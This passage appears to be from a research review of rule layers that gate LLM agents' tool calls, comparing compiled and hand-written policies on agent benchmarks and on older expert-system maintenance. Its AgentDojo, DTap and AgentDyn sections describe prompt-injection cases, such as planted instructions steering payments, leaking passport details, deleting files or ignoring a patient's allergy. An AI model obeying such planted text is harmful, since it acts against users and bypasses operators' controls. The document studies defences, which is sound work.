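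The screen raises a warning when a rule would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. Yu and colleagues chose that threshold knowing about the faulty payment rule, which is the only one the screen has caught, so the screen's reliability on other errors is unknown. It raised no warnings for the airline or the shop, although one airline rule would have refused five of six bookings, which is just below the threshold. Many such refusals came from the strict reading of the confirmation clause. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking the user to confirm again, but recorded conversations cannot show this.

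The screen also needs recordings of an agent that works without the rules. It could not evaluate the rule for sending travel certificates because no successful conversation contained such a call. A company with a new tool may have the same problem with all its rules for that tool.

### A basic-economy rule that covered too much

The basic-economy error that the NOMOS gate shared with its checker arose because the compiler bound the policy's ban on flight changes to a tool that the airline also uses for cabin-only changes. The policy permits cabin-only changes on these tickets, but the rule's predicate tests only whether the ticket is basic economy, so the gate refused both kinds of change.

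No structural check could find this error, because the predicate reads the reservation number, which the tool accepts, and returns the correct result for the ticket. But the binding applies to more calls than the clause does. A correct rule would also compare the requested flights with the existing ones and block the call only if they differ.

Comparison with a hand-written set of rules did not reveal the error either, because the person who wrote them had made the same mistake. The hand-written rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled airline rules would have refused in the recorded conversations, which looked like strong evidence for the compiler. The researchers found the error by giving a language model the full policy, asking it to review refusals from successful conversations, and checking its objections against the transcripts. Four refusals of cabin changes in the sample were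 wrong.

A rule can also be bound to too few tools. The shop's policy requires confirmation before any change to the database, but the compiled rule did not guard the tool that changes a customer's stored address. The agent made nine such changes without valid confirmation. Other clauses produced no rule. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. The hand-written rules would have refused some of the unguarded agent's calls. The compiled rules caught 97% of those calls at the airline and 81% at the shop.

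### Accuracy of rules written by language models

Wang and colleagues tested rules that OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, wrote in AgentSpec's language. They gave o1 sample rules and, in two of the three settings, some of the risky cases. On the remaining cases, the rules stopped 87.26% of risky program code. In the third setting, self-driving cars, o1 received no sample cases, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios.

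For household robots, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally the definition of recall, so these two figures don't show whether the rules more often missed risky cases or stopped safe ones.

Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. A rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine, and a rule protecting configuration files covered only the files in the examples. In the driving tests, the generated rule stopped the car abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas a hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances. A more recent model might avoid some of these errors, but it would still have to guess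 what a vague instruction was meant to permit.

Zwerdling and colleagues' system turns its examples of permitted and forbidden requests into tests, has a model write guard code, and returns any failures to the model until the code passes or the attempts run out. This repairs many programming errors, but the tests come from the same interpretation of the policy as the code. If the model misreads a refund deadline, it can write the wrong test and then code that passes it.

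The researchers therefore wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data. Code from GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when people had linked the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done so. The code failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, partly because the model had invented elements that stopped the code from finishing. The fully automatic guards raised average success from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Imperfect rules can thus improve results on such tasks while also refusing some legitimate requests.

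The design lets guards read the conversation, for example to check whether the customer agreed to a cancellation. However, *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the guards in the released code have no access to the chat history, so they cannot enforce such requirements.

AutoCedar separates interpreting the written policy from writing the rules. A model first restates each requirement as a small condition, which a person or another model approves. The program uses the approved conditions to calculate the minimum set of requests that the rules must allow and, where the written policy settles the matter, the maximum set that they may allow. A model then writes the rules, and a solver checks them against both limits. If the rules allow too much, the model receives an example of a request to exclude and tries again, but it cannot change the limits.

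AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the reference policy for 178 of 200 written requirements, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The requirements were exact specifications that a model had rewritten in ordinary English, so each had a definite answer, which requirements in a real manual may not have.

The solver cannot correct an error in the vocabulary either. In the album example, an author might record only that a user has the role "band member". The approved condition then lets members of any band download the album. The final policy can still pass every check, so the reviewer has to notice that the data should connect each album to its band.

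### Counting blocks in a medical benchmark

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a much longer policy. Earlier researchers had written 88 rules for agents that handle medical records in the MedAgentBench benchmark, and had programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues had one model write Cedar policies from the full text. Cedar's tools checked for invalid, contradictory or ineffective policies, and a second model judged whether the policies matched the meaning of the text.

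The researchers then replayed recorded agent runs through the new policies. The policies would have blocked at least one step in 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, all recorded with the agent already working under the hand-written rules. They would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record.

Mondl and colleagues take the high block rate as evidence that their policies cover more of the original text. That is plausible, but they did not check whether each block was right or measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. A rule that refused every write would have an even higher block rate. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing. Each fired 416 times across all the tests, as one would expect if both refused the same writes whatever the agent had said beforehand.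 A hospital would need clinicians to review a sample of permitted writes to tell good coverage from an unusable system.

Some of the rules also came from outside the policy. To make the comparison with the earlier work fair, the researchers had a model copy restrictions from the earlier system's code, such as a required priority code for certain orders. They labelled the source of each rule, so readers can tell these restrictions from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that overly narrow rules can lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

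### Hand-written and compiled rules compared

Yu and colleagues compared three sets of airline rules under the same gate. The table shows the average success rate over five attempts at each task, and the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded:

| Source of the rules | Rules enforced | Reported cost of preparation | Average success | All five succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled with a local 26-billion-parameter model | 10 | 40 model calls, no fee | 47.6% | 32.0% |
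| Compiled with a larger commercial model | 14 | 40 model calls, $1.02 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Written by hand | 16 | An engineer's time, not measured | 42.8% | 28.0% |

The local model's rules had an average success rate 4.8 points higher than the hand-written rules, a difference just outside the margin of error. The other differences involving the local model's rules could be due to chance. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for any of the three sets.

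A higher success rate does not mean that the rules are a better translation. A smaller rule set restricts the agent less, and omitting clauses may not lower the benchmark score. The cost comparison is also incomplete because Yu and colleagues did not measure the work of writing the predicates and the two tables that the compiler needs. That work may be worthwhile for an organisation that compiles many policies with the same vocabulary, but less so for one with a dozen stable rules. The compiler is proprietary, so outsiders can read the rules it produced but cannot repeat the compilation.

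Hand-written rules did better in Wang and colleagues' tests. They prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios, while o1's rules did so in five. They also stopped every hazardous household task, and the completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But people also make errors when translating policies into rules, as Reddy and colleagues did with their baggage gate.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) designed the policy in *ToolGuardian* themselves, as a logic program in which rules derive conclusions from facts. One rule denies a tool that can both run system commands and use the network. Other rules cover combinations of actions that may each be acceptable alone, such as reading a customer database and then posting an update to an outside service.

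The logic program decided all 20 test scenarios correctly, as did an ordinary Python program and a language model with complete written instructions. Ravindran and Deochake had developed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show mainly that all three versions implemented the intended policy. When they removed the rules about combinations from the Python version, it wrongly allowed 4 of the 20 scenarios. On this small test, the policy's content mattered more than the language used to express it. They found that running the logic program took almost no resources, while most of the effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing exceptions and checking the decisions.

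### Clauses that were wrong or unsuitable

Even an accurate translation of a policy can produce a rule the organisation does not want. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for its simulated bank. Their first version required a separate confirmation before account changes. Customers in the benchmark give one instruction and never answer questions, so the clause stopped the agent from completing legitimate tasks. The researchers revised it to require that the customer's own messages ask for the change, then recompiled the policy. A real bank might prefer the original clause because its customers can reply.

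Policy documents also contain sentences that nobody intended as business rules. The shop's policy includes an instruction to collect all the items a customer wants to change before calling the tool. This is advice to the model on how to use the software, but the compiler turned it into a rule that blocks calls with mismatched item counts. The rule may be useful, but the person responsible for the shop's exchange policy might be surprised to find it and would need the source sentence beside it to see where it came from.

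## Experiments with inputs and actions the rules did not anticipate

Even a rule that matches its policy clause covers only the cases its writers anticipated. In experiments, cases have fallen outside the rules in five ways. A policy clause may have no corresponding rule. A predicate may test something simpler than its clause requires. A tool may have effects that the gate cannot compute in advance. The rules may not distinguish a legitimate request from an attack. The harm may come from what the agent says, which leaves no tool call to refuse.

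Missing rules and crude predicates mostly let harmful calls through, while unknown effects and look-alike requests mostly make the gate refuse useful work. A low rate of harm therefore means little without knowing how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

### Clauses without a rule

In the τ²-bench shop, the NOMOS gate of Yu and colleagues let 40 forbidden calls through. Of these, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One clause restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. Five more calls skipped a required order lookup, which also had no rule. The remaining 14 broke the confirmation clause, mostly through the address tool, which the compiled rule did not guard.

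The gate applied its rules correctly to the 21 calls. Suppose a customer with a delivered order confirms a refund to a card she did not pay with. The gate allows the refund because the order has the right status, the customer has identified herself and confirmed, and no other rule applies. An employee who knew the policy might have noticed that the refund was going to a different card from the one she used to pay.

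### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Attackers use prompt injection to create cases the rules did not anticipate, for example by planting instructions in a hotel review or a shared file. The user has asked for something harmless and usually never sees the planted text.

AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark of such attacks, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated suites: a bank account, a travel service, an office with email, calendar and files, and a company's Slack chat. Each suite also has a list of attacker goals, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same suite, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 pairs. Attack success is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.

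Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each suite and compiled it into three or four rules. The most important rule refuses an action if the user did not name its target, which may be a payee, a chat channel, a web address or a file. For payments, the rule also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history. The table gives the results for their 26-billion-parameter agent:

| Suite | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Benign utility, no gate | Benign utility, gate |
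|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The travel agent completed one fewer of its 20 tasks, and the bank agent lost 8.3 points. Both losses could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for chance to explain. The office agent completed 26 of its 40 tasks instead of 35, and the Slack agent completed 3 of its 21 instead of 19.

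In the banking tests, some of which added false claims that the customer had approved the action, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 183 of 432 pairs. The gate blocked every attempt, so the zero attack success rate at the bank was not due to a cautious model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the same rules again kept the bank's rate at zero.

Yu and colleagues could largely have anticipated these attacks, however, because they wrote the policies for a benchmark whose attacks were already published. They also designed two of the predicates with three of the benchmark's suites in mind. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks often overstate how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts. Defences that track where data came from held up better than filters that look for suspicious wording. This is mildly encouraging for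 a rule about who named the target.

### Predicates that test less than the clause

Five attacks succeeded in the gated travel suite. In four of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular place, which requires no tool call. The fifth added an entry to the user's calendar.

The written policy allows only calendar entries whose title and participants the user has requested, but the compiled predicate only tests whether the user has asked for some change, for instance by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. This user had asked the agent to send an email, so the predicate was true and the gate allowed the calendar entry. The same predicate also blocked a legitimate request to "add an event", because "add" was not among the verbs it looked for.

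A second compilation of the same policy happened to give the calendar tool the stricter test, which checks whether the user named the target. On replay, that version blocks the planted entry. It would probably block some legitimate entries too, because in some tasks the agent composes the title from a template. Unless someone compared the rule with the policy clause behind it, a company would get one version or the other by chance, depending on a single compiler run.

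A check that the user named a file can fail in a similar way. The office gate looks for the file's number in the user's request, but it cannot distinguish a file number from other numbers. In one run under attack, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user wanted deleted. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked for. The gate allowed this because the request contained a "1" as the number of a list item.

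The bank has a similar weakness despite its perfect score. Its policy forbids payments that the customer has not requested, but the predicate treats any payment to a previous payee as requested. In 8 of 288 attack pairs, planted instructions led the agent to send money to such a payee, for a total of $710. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 pairs, and the payments totaled $41,250. AgentDojo did not count these runs as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker, even though the customer had not requested the payments.

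Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested one. They also warn that a rule that depends on the transaction history is only as reliable as the process that writes it.

### Legitimate requests that look like attacks

On Slack, the gate prevented the attacks but also most of the legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team, the agent has to open a link that the user never typed. An attack can also make the agent open a link or message somebody the user never mentioned. In both cases, the target appears in a tool result but not in the user's messages. The predicate therefore receives the same facts, and a deterministic gate has to give both calls the same answer.

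The amount of legitimate work the gate blocks therefore depends largely on whether the user named the targets or the agent found them by reading. Bank customers mostly pay people they name or have paid before. In one banking task, however, the agent must pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file, and the gate refused that payment just as it would have refused a planted one.

Yu and colleagues support this explanation by showing that the gate's rules about targets allowed 29 legitimate changes in the ordinary tasks of the other three suites, so the gate did not refuse every change. However, they formed the explanation after seeing the results and have not used it to predict how much the gate would hinder ordinary tasks in a new setting.

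A company could widen the rule to accept, for example, any existing channel or any link to its own website. This might restore much of the lost work, but each addition also gives planted instructions another target that the gate will accept. The experiments did not measure this tradeoff.

A harmful action can pass a rule because it resembles a permitted one. In one travel run with Llama, the user named an address for an ordinary email, and planted instructions led the agent to send passport and card details to that address. The written policy forbids sending such details to addresses the user did not name, so even a perfect translation of the clause would have allowed this email.

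Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the agent must take from content it finds rather than from the user's request. Some requests specify both the action and its details, such as a change to a stated address. Others specify the action but leave a detail, such as the amount of a bill, to be found in a document. In the most open requests, even the action comes from the document, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open requests, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% in the other two categories.

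Three systems that restrict an agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% in every category. Progent and DRIFT did so on many of the most open-ended requests by permitting only tools that read data, which is little help when a user wants the agent to complete a to-do list. DRIFT lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points.

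AgentDojo may understate such costs, because most of its tasks let an agent plan every step in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 of the 97 tasks in which the agent has to adapt its plan. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to adapt. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The table shows how many of these tasks three models completed when there was no attack:

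| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start, so the agent cannot add a step that becomes necessary later. Tool Filter also selects the tools at the start and often leaves out one the agent will need. Progent can update its permissions during the task, but with many tools and long tasks it gradually blocked most of the useful tools. DRIFT also starts from a plan but uses a model to review departures from it, which may explain why it preserved the most work.

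These systems derive their restrictions from each user's request, whereas a company's rule layer derives them from a standing policy. The models tested are also old by now. But CaMeL's result of zero follows from its design, so a newer model would face the same restriction. A company's rules would cause a similar problem if they permitted only a sequence of steps that somebody had foreseen.

### Tools with effects the gate cannot determine

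Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on a much larger set of attacks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a benchmark with 50 simulated environments. They used seven of its domains, including telecom, travel, finance and medicine. For each of 199 tools, LeanGuard had a contract stating what arguments the tool accepts and what it reads or changes. If LeanGuard cannot determine from the contract what a call would do, it refuses the call.

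LeanGuard could not determine the effects of 13% of the calls it stopped in the attack runs. This figure excludes the medical domain, where a separate problem distorted the results. In the ordinary runs, the share was 15%. Some of these calls also broke another rule, so LeanGuard would have stopped them anyway.

Almost half of all such calls were general shell commands. A shell tool passes a line of text to the operating system, so the same tool can list a folder or erase it. A contract cannot describe the effect of "run this command" in the way it can for "refund this order". The rest included many everyday actions, such as an order to buy shares at the market price, which does not state how much the customer will pay. In telecom, LeanGuard stopped attempts to write records with fields that nobody had reviewed.

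Refusing these calls seems to have caused relatively few failures in ordinary runs. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 ordinary runs that succeeded without LeanGuard and failed with it. An undetermined effect was the first reason for a refusal in only 67 of them, 60 of which were in finance. The true number may be higher, because a run that first failed for lack of permission could have reached a call with unknown effects later.

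An organisation can reduce the problem by changing its tools. It might replace the general shell with separate tools for listing, copying and deleting files, or require a maximum price on every share order. If it replaces the shell, somebody has to decide which of the shell's uses the agent needs.

### LeanGuard's read-only deployment

In the DTap experiment, LeanGuard applied a very strict form of default deny. The agent could read the customer's own records and public data, but it had no permission to change anything, and no person was available to approve a change.

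The tests covered both indirect attacks, with instructions planted in content, and direct attacks, with instructions in the messages addressed to the agent. Averaged over five Qwen models, direct attack success fell from 57.9% to 5.9% and indirect attack success from 22.3% to 3.8%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The domains differed widely:

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate | Direct attack success, no gate | Direct attack success, gate |
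|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer files | 22.2% | 3.0% | – | – |

Performance in the telecom domain did not drop because its ordinary tasks rarely require changing data. An agent that only answers questions about bills and tariffs can work under a read-only gate, which is simple to write and check. Because LeanGuard allowed no changes, the result does not show that it can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

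In travel and finance, LeanGuard stopped every direct attack but also every ordinary task, as switching the agent off would have done. Sankar and colleagues therefore describe the zero attack success rates as an upper limit on the protection a more permissive policy would offer.

The medical figures are harder to use. LeanGuard denied patient registration at the start, so most later steps failed because the patient did not exist. This accounts for 992 of the 1,918 lost runs. Another 810 first failed because the agent lacked permission to make a necessary change, such as a booking or a trade. Excluding the medical domain, ordinary task completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and direct attack success fell from 59.9% to 2.5%.

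All these rates also exclude runs that the benchmark could not score, many of which exceeded the model's context window. These exclusions numbered 1,336 without LeanGuard and 1,832 with it, so small differences between the two conditions mean little. The loss of ordinary work is far too large for these exclusions to explain.

### Harm in what the agent says

Even in the read-only deployment, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no tool calls in 158 of them and only calls that read data in the other 131. The harm was in the agent's reply, which might misstate a bill, invent a company policy or give a manipulated diagnosis.

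In customer service and travel, Sankar and colleagues looked separately at attacks that the benchmark judges only by what the agent says. The success rate of these attacks fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, perhaps partly because refused calls deprived the agent of information it needed for the harmful reply. In medicine, five types of direct attack still succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases. One type aims to make the agent ignore a patient's allergy, which it can do by recommending the wrong drug.

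Better rules about refunds or bookings cannot close this gap, because a gate on tool calls does not check the agent's replies. A company could also gate every reply, but it would then need a predicate that tests whether the reply is true or safe. Software can check a stated bill against the billing record, but judging a diagnosis takes a model or a clinician, and a model, like any fallible predicate, will miss some violations and raise false alarms. For routine figures, it may be simpler to have ordinary software insert the amount so that the agent never writes it.

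### The cost of each response to an uncovered case

When no rule fits a case, the gate can let the call run, refuse it, ask a second model or ask a person.

When calls that no rule covers are allowed to run, a gap in the rules can go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues compiled an early set of office rules in which five of the six bindings never blocked anything because of mismatched argument names. Attack success was 7.7%, compared with 7.3% without a gate. The agent completed 87.5% of its ordinary tasks, the same as without a gate, so a manager who watched only the completed work would have had no reason to suspect the rules.

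How much default deny reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how many of the necessary actions somebody has already authorised. In DTap's telecom domain, reading was nearly always enough, but in travel and finance, refusing every change made the agent useless. The NOMOS result on Slack is another example. That gate allows tools without rules by default, but its main rule refuses every target the user did not name, so it applies default deny to targets.

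A refusal under such a strict policy is also weak evidence that something is wrong, because most refusals would come from missing permissions. Sankar and colleagues checked recordings of unguarded DTap runs in six domains and found that LeanGuard would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of attack runs and 76.2% of ordinary ones.

A second model might recognise that an unfamiliar link belongs to the task. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one such guard model, which checks an agent's steps before its tools run. Yu and colleagues compared several approaches on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

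| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeat the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| A model chooses the tools for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| A model writes Progent's rules for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate with fixed rules | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Repeating the request loses almost no useful work but fails to stop most of the attacks. The two defences in which a model decides what a task needs stop more attacks, but they lose more useful work than the fixed rules do. Progent's remaining failures all occurred in tasks where the user had not named the payee's account, so a rule based on the request could not specify it. The fixed policy did better on those tasks because it contained a general requirement about payees. The difference in benign utility between Progent and the NOMOS gate could be due to chance.

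Models that screen unfamiliar text for planted instructions can remove helpful instructions or miss attacks. On Li and colleagues' tasks, a filter called ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to zero because it also removed helpful instructions. Another filter, PromptGuard2, left ordinary work intact but reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 27.2%. Neither experiment tested the arrangement that would best suit a rule layer, in which rules decide the cases they cover and a model handles only the rest.

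Asking a person is the obvious choice when an action is unusual and hard to reverse. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in an evaluation of advice for industrial plants. It accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers when a model has poor evidence or insufficient authority. In one test case, the model must refer the decision to someone else instead of proposing to adjust the equipment. A model that misidentifies a fault can still give an acceptable answer if it recommends waiting and checking.

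Misra and colleagues do not measure how much work this creates for plant operators. Agent benchmarks don't help either, because they usually have nobody to answer the agent's questions. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and then failed the task, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking. A hospital or bank might want an agent to ask some of those questions.

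The Slack results give a rough estimate of the work of reviewing the gate's refusals. The gated agent completed 16 fewer of the 21 tasks than the unguarded one. If an employee had approved the legitimate calls that the gate refused, most of those 16 tasks might have succeeded, but about three quarters of the 21 tasks would have needed the employee's attention. The employee would also have had to judge whether each link or channel belonged to the task, which may take as long as sending the message.

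## Studies of how people read, edit and maintain rules

An employee who reviews an agent's refused calls, or a compliance officer who approves its rules, can correct only the mistakes they notice. Explicit rules should make mistakes easier to notice because people can read them. Experiments on small rule sets support this, especially when the rules are in tables. Large rule sets are much harder to work with, because someone can understand each rule and still fail to foresee the effect of a change.

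### Reading and writing small rule sets

A rule author can present the same rules as a table, a list of sentences or a tree. A tree starts with one question, such as "is the order more than 30 days old?", and each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of written rule, one whose conditions each test a single input, such as the amount, and one whose conditions can combine several inputs in a formula. People answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables.

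This supports the long-standing preference for tables in business rule systems. But the participants used predictive models of the kind software derives from data, so they had no policy manual to compare with the rules. A compliance officer also has to notice when the rules omit a clause or depart from one, which is harder than looking up the answer for a given case.

Writing rules is a separate skill from reading them. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, Halverson (1993) had 30 undergraduates write rules in an eight-week study. After four weeks, their decision tables covered cases significantly more consistently than their IF-THEN rules. A table may help because its author can see neighbouring combinations of inputs while filling one in. The students were new to both formats, so experienced analysts might show a smaller difference.

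People generally find a few long rules harder to follow than a larger number of short ones with the same total length.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose the shop has 200 rules, including these three:

- A customer who has spent at least $1,000 in the past year is a gold customer.
- Gold customers get free shipping.
- Gold customers may return an order for up to 60 days.

The marketing manager wants to offer free shipping to more people, so she lowers the spending threshold from $1,000 to $500. She understands the rule, and her edit does what she intended. But it also allows the agent to refund 45-day-old orders for everyone who spent between $500 and $1,000, because the returns rule relies on the same threshold. The employee responsible for returns has no reason to reread that rule, since nobody has edited it.

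To predict the effect of her edit, the manager would have to find every rule that mentions gold customers, then every rule that uses their results, and work out which of them can apply to the same case. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 different cases, and twenty allow more than a million. A solver can find a refund that the edit has made possible, but somebody still has to run the solver and decide whether the shop should pay that refund.

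### XCON's 6,200 rules

The best-known account of this problem comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. From the early 1980s, DEC used a rule-based program called XCON to check customers' orders, add missing components and work out how everything fitted into the cabinets. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly difficult to change.

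Much of the change was unavoidable because DEC kept introducing new products. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year, and says the most serious drawback of the approach is the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

A single XCON rule was fairly easy to read. *Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) gives a typical example in plain English. Under this rule, XCON finds a suitable power supply and adds it to the order if the current step is assigning a power supply, a certain module is in a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has space, no power supply is available, and the required voltage and frequency are known.

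The first condition controls when the rule can run, rather than describing anything electrical. XCON was a production system, so any rule could run once its conditions matched, but the program had to configure a computer in a sensible order. DEC's developers therefore added conditions to control the timing of each rule. Other rules switched the "assigning a power supply" step on and off, and if several rules were ready at once, the engine's built-in strategy determined which one ran. Neumann reprints part of a run in which XCON enters the power-supply step six times in about 200 cycles. Anyone who edited a rule for that step had to consider all six points in the process, and other customer orders could produce different sequences.

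Neumann also summarises Soloway and colleagues' findings on how intelligible the rules were. Over the years, developers had used tricks to force rules to run in a particular order. Some rules also served more than one situation, so a developer who changed a rule could not be sure what it had originally been for. A condition that looked unnecessary for one purpose might have been essential for another.

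People had the same difficulty with MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. One of its rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't explain that the drug can stain growing teeth. Without that reason, a reader cannot tell whether it is safe to make an exception for a life-threatening infection. People who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify. Storing the policy sentence beside each of an agent's rules helps a reader check the translation, but the sentence may not explain why the organisation wanted the restriction.

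DEC responded by creating a rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Developers could group rules by subtask and give a subtask a standard sequence of steps, such as proposing options, eliminating unsuitable ones, applying the chosen one and evaluating the result. Templates limited the forms that rules could take, which discouraged new tricks. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while DEC was still writing it, so their paper is better evidence about XCON's problems than about whether RIME solved them.

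Other developers of the period also found rule bases hard to maintain. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, discuss a rule base that turned astronomers' observing proposals into details for planning and scheduling. Maintainers could not easily tell what else a new rule would affect. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attribute maintenance problems to rules that do not specify the function they perform. They propose that each rule name an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and that separate methods define how to carry it out.

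A rule layer for an agent can avoid some of XCON's difficulties because it doesn't have to construct anything in sequence, and in languages such as Cedar the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Rules that share facts, or whose purpose people have forgotten, can still cause trouble, as with the gold customers. The agent experiments also used much smaller rule sets. Reddy and colleagues used four gates and Yu and colleagues enforced at most 16 airline rules, so neither experiment shows how well a company could maintain thousands of rules for an agent over several years.

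### Rule checking in five Dutch government bodies

In *Identifying Challenges in BRM Implementations Regarding the Verification and Validation Capabilities* (2017), Smit, Versendaal and Zoet asked 44 experts what makes it hard to check the large sets of rules that governments use to apply tax, benefit and immigration law to millions of cases. The core group came from five Dutch bodies responsible for tax and customs, immigration, employee insurance, education and social security. Twenty-four of the experts took part in focus groups in early 2014. All 44 then answered three rounds of questionnaires by email, which made it easier to disagree with colleagues. The researchers kept the 17 challenges on which a majority agreed.

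The experts' jobs suggest who writes and checks rules in these organisations. Seven of the ten people in the focus groups on logical checks were business rule analysts. The fourteen people in the groups on intended behaviour included five policy advisers and four analysts. Specialists therefore appear to do much of the writing, and policy staff help review the results. But the researchers chose participants for their expertise, so these numbers don't cover everyone who edits rules.

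Smit and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether rules are well formed and logically consistent, from validation, which checks whether they do what the organisation intended. For the refund table, verification would find the missing case of a $450 refund on an old order. Validation would ask whether 30 days was the right limit. The experts described weaknesses in both:

| Task | Practice the experts described |
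|---|---|
| Finding logical errors | Mostly manual checks, sometimes in a spreadsheet separate from the rule editor |
| Remembering past errors | Staff tested for a newly found error for a few weeks, then forgot about it |
| Testing a changed rule | Cases from the previous year, which often did not cover the change |
| Finding everything a legal change affects | Reviewers worked it out in their heads, without software support |
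| Reviewing the rules as a whole | Reviewers received large numbers of rules without a clear structure |

Some organisations had automatic checks but did not trust them. One participant said a tool's quality summary sometimes gave very bad rules 10 out of 10 and perfectly sound rules 7.

Making rules easier to read could also make them harder to check. The organisations had adapted their rule languages to sound more natural, so that lawyers and policy staff could work with them. But the new wording no longer closely matched the rules' formal structure, so software could analyse less of it. Many early versions were on paper or in wiki-style databases, where software couldn't check them at all. Staff therefore found logical errors only after the rules had been put into an executable system.

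Legal experts and rule analysts also wanted to review different things. The analysts worked with small building blocks, but the legal experts were used to judging a complete set of decisions and said they could not validate isolated pieces. For example, a lawyer may see no problem with the sentence "gold customers may return an order for up to 60 days" until they learn who counts as gold.

Time pressure made these problems worse. Managers wanted validation done faster or with fewer people, and one participant said a shortage of resources was normal. Teams often left out the IT staff who would implement the rules, and those staff then rejected the finished work and sent it back. The organisations also seldom checked that the plain-language versions on websites and in leaflets matched the rules, so a citizen could receive an explanation that differed from the decision.

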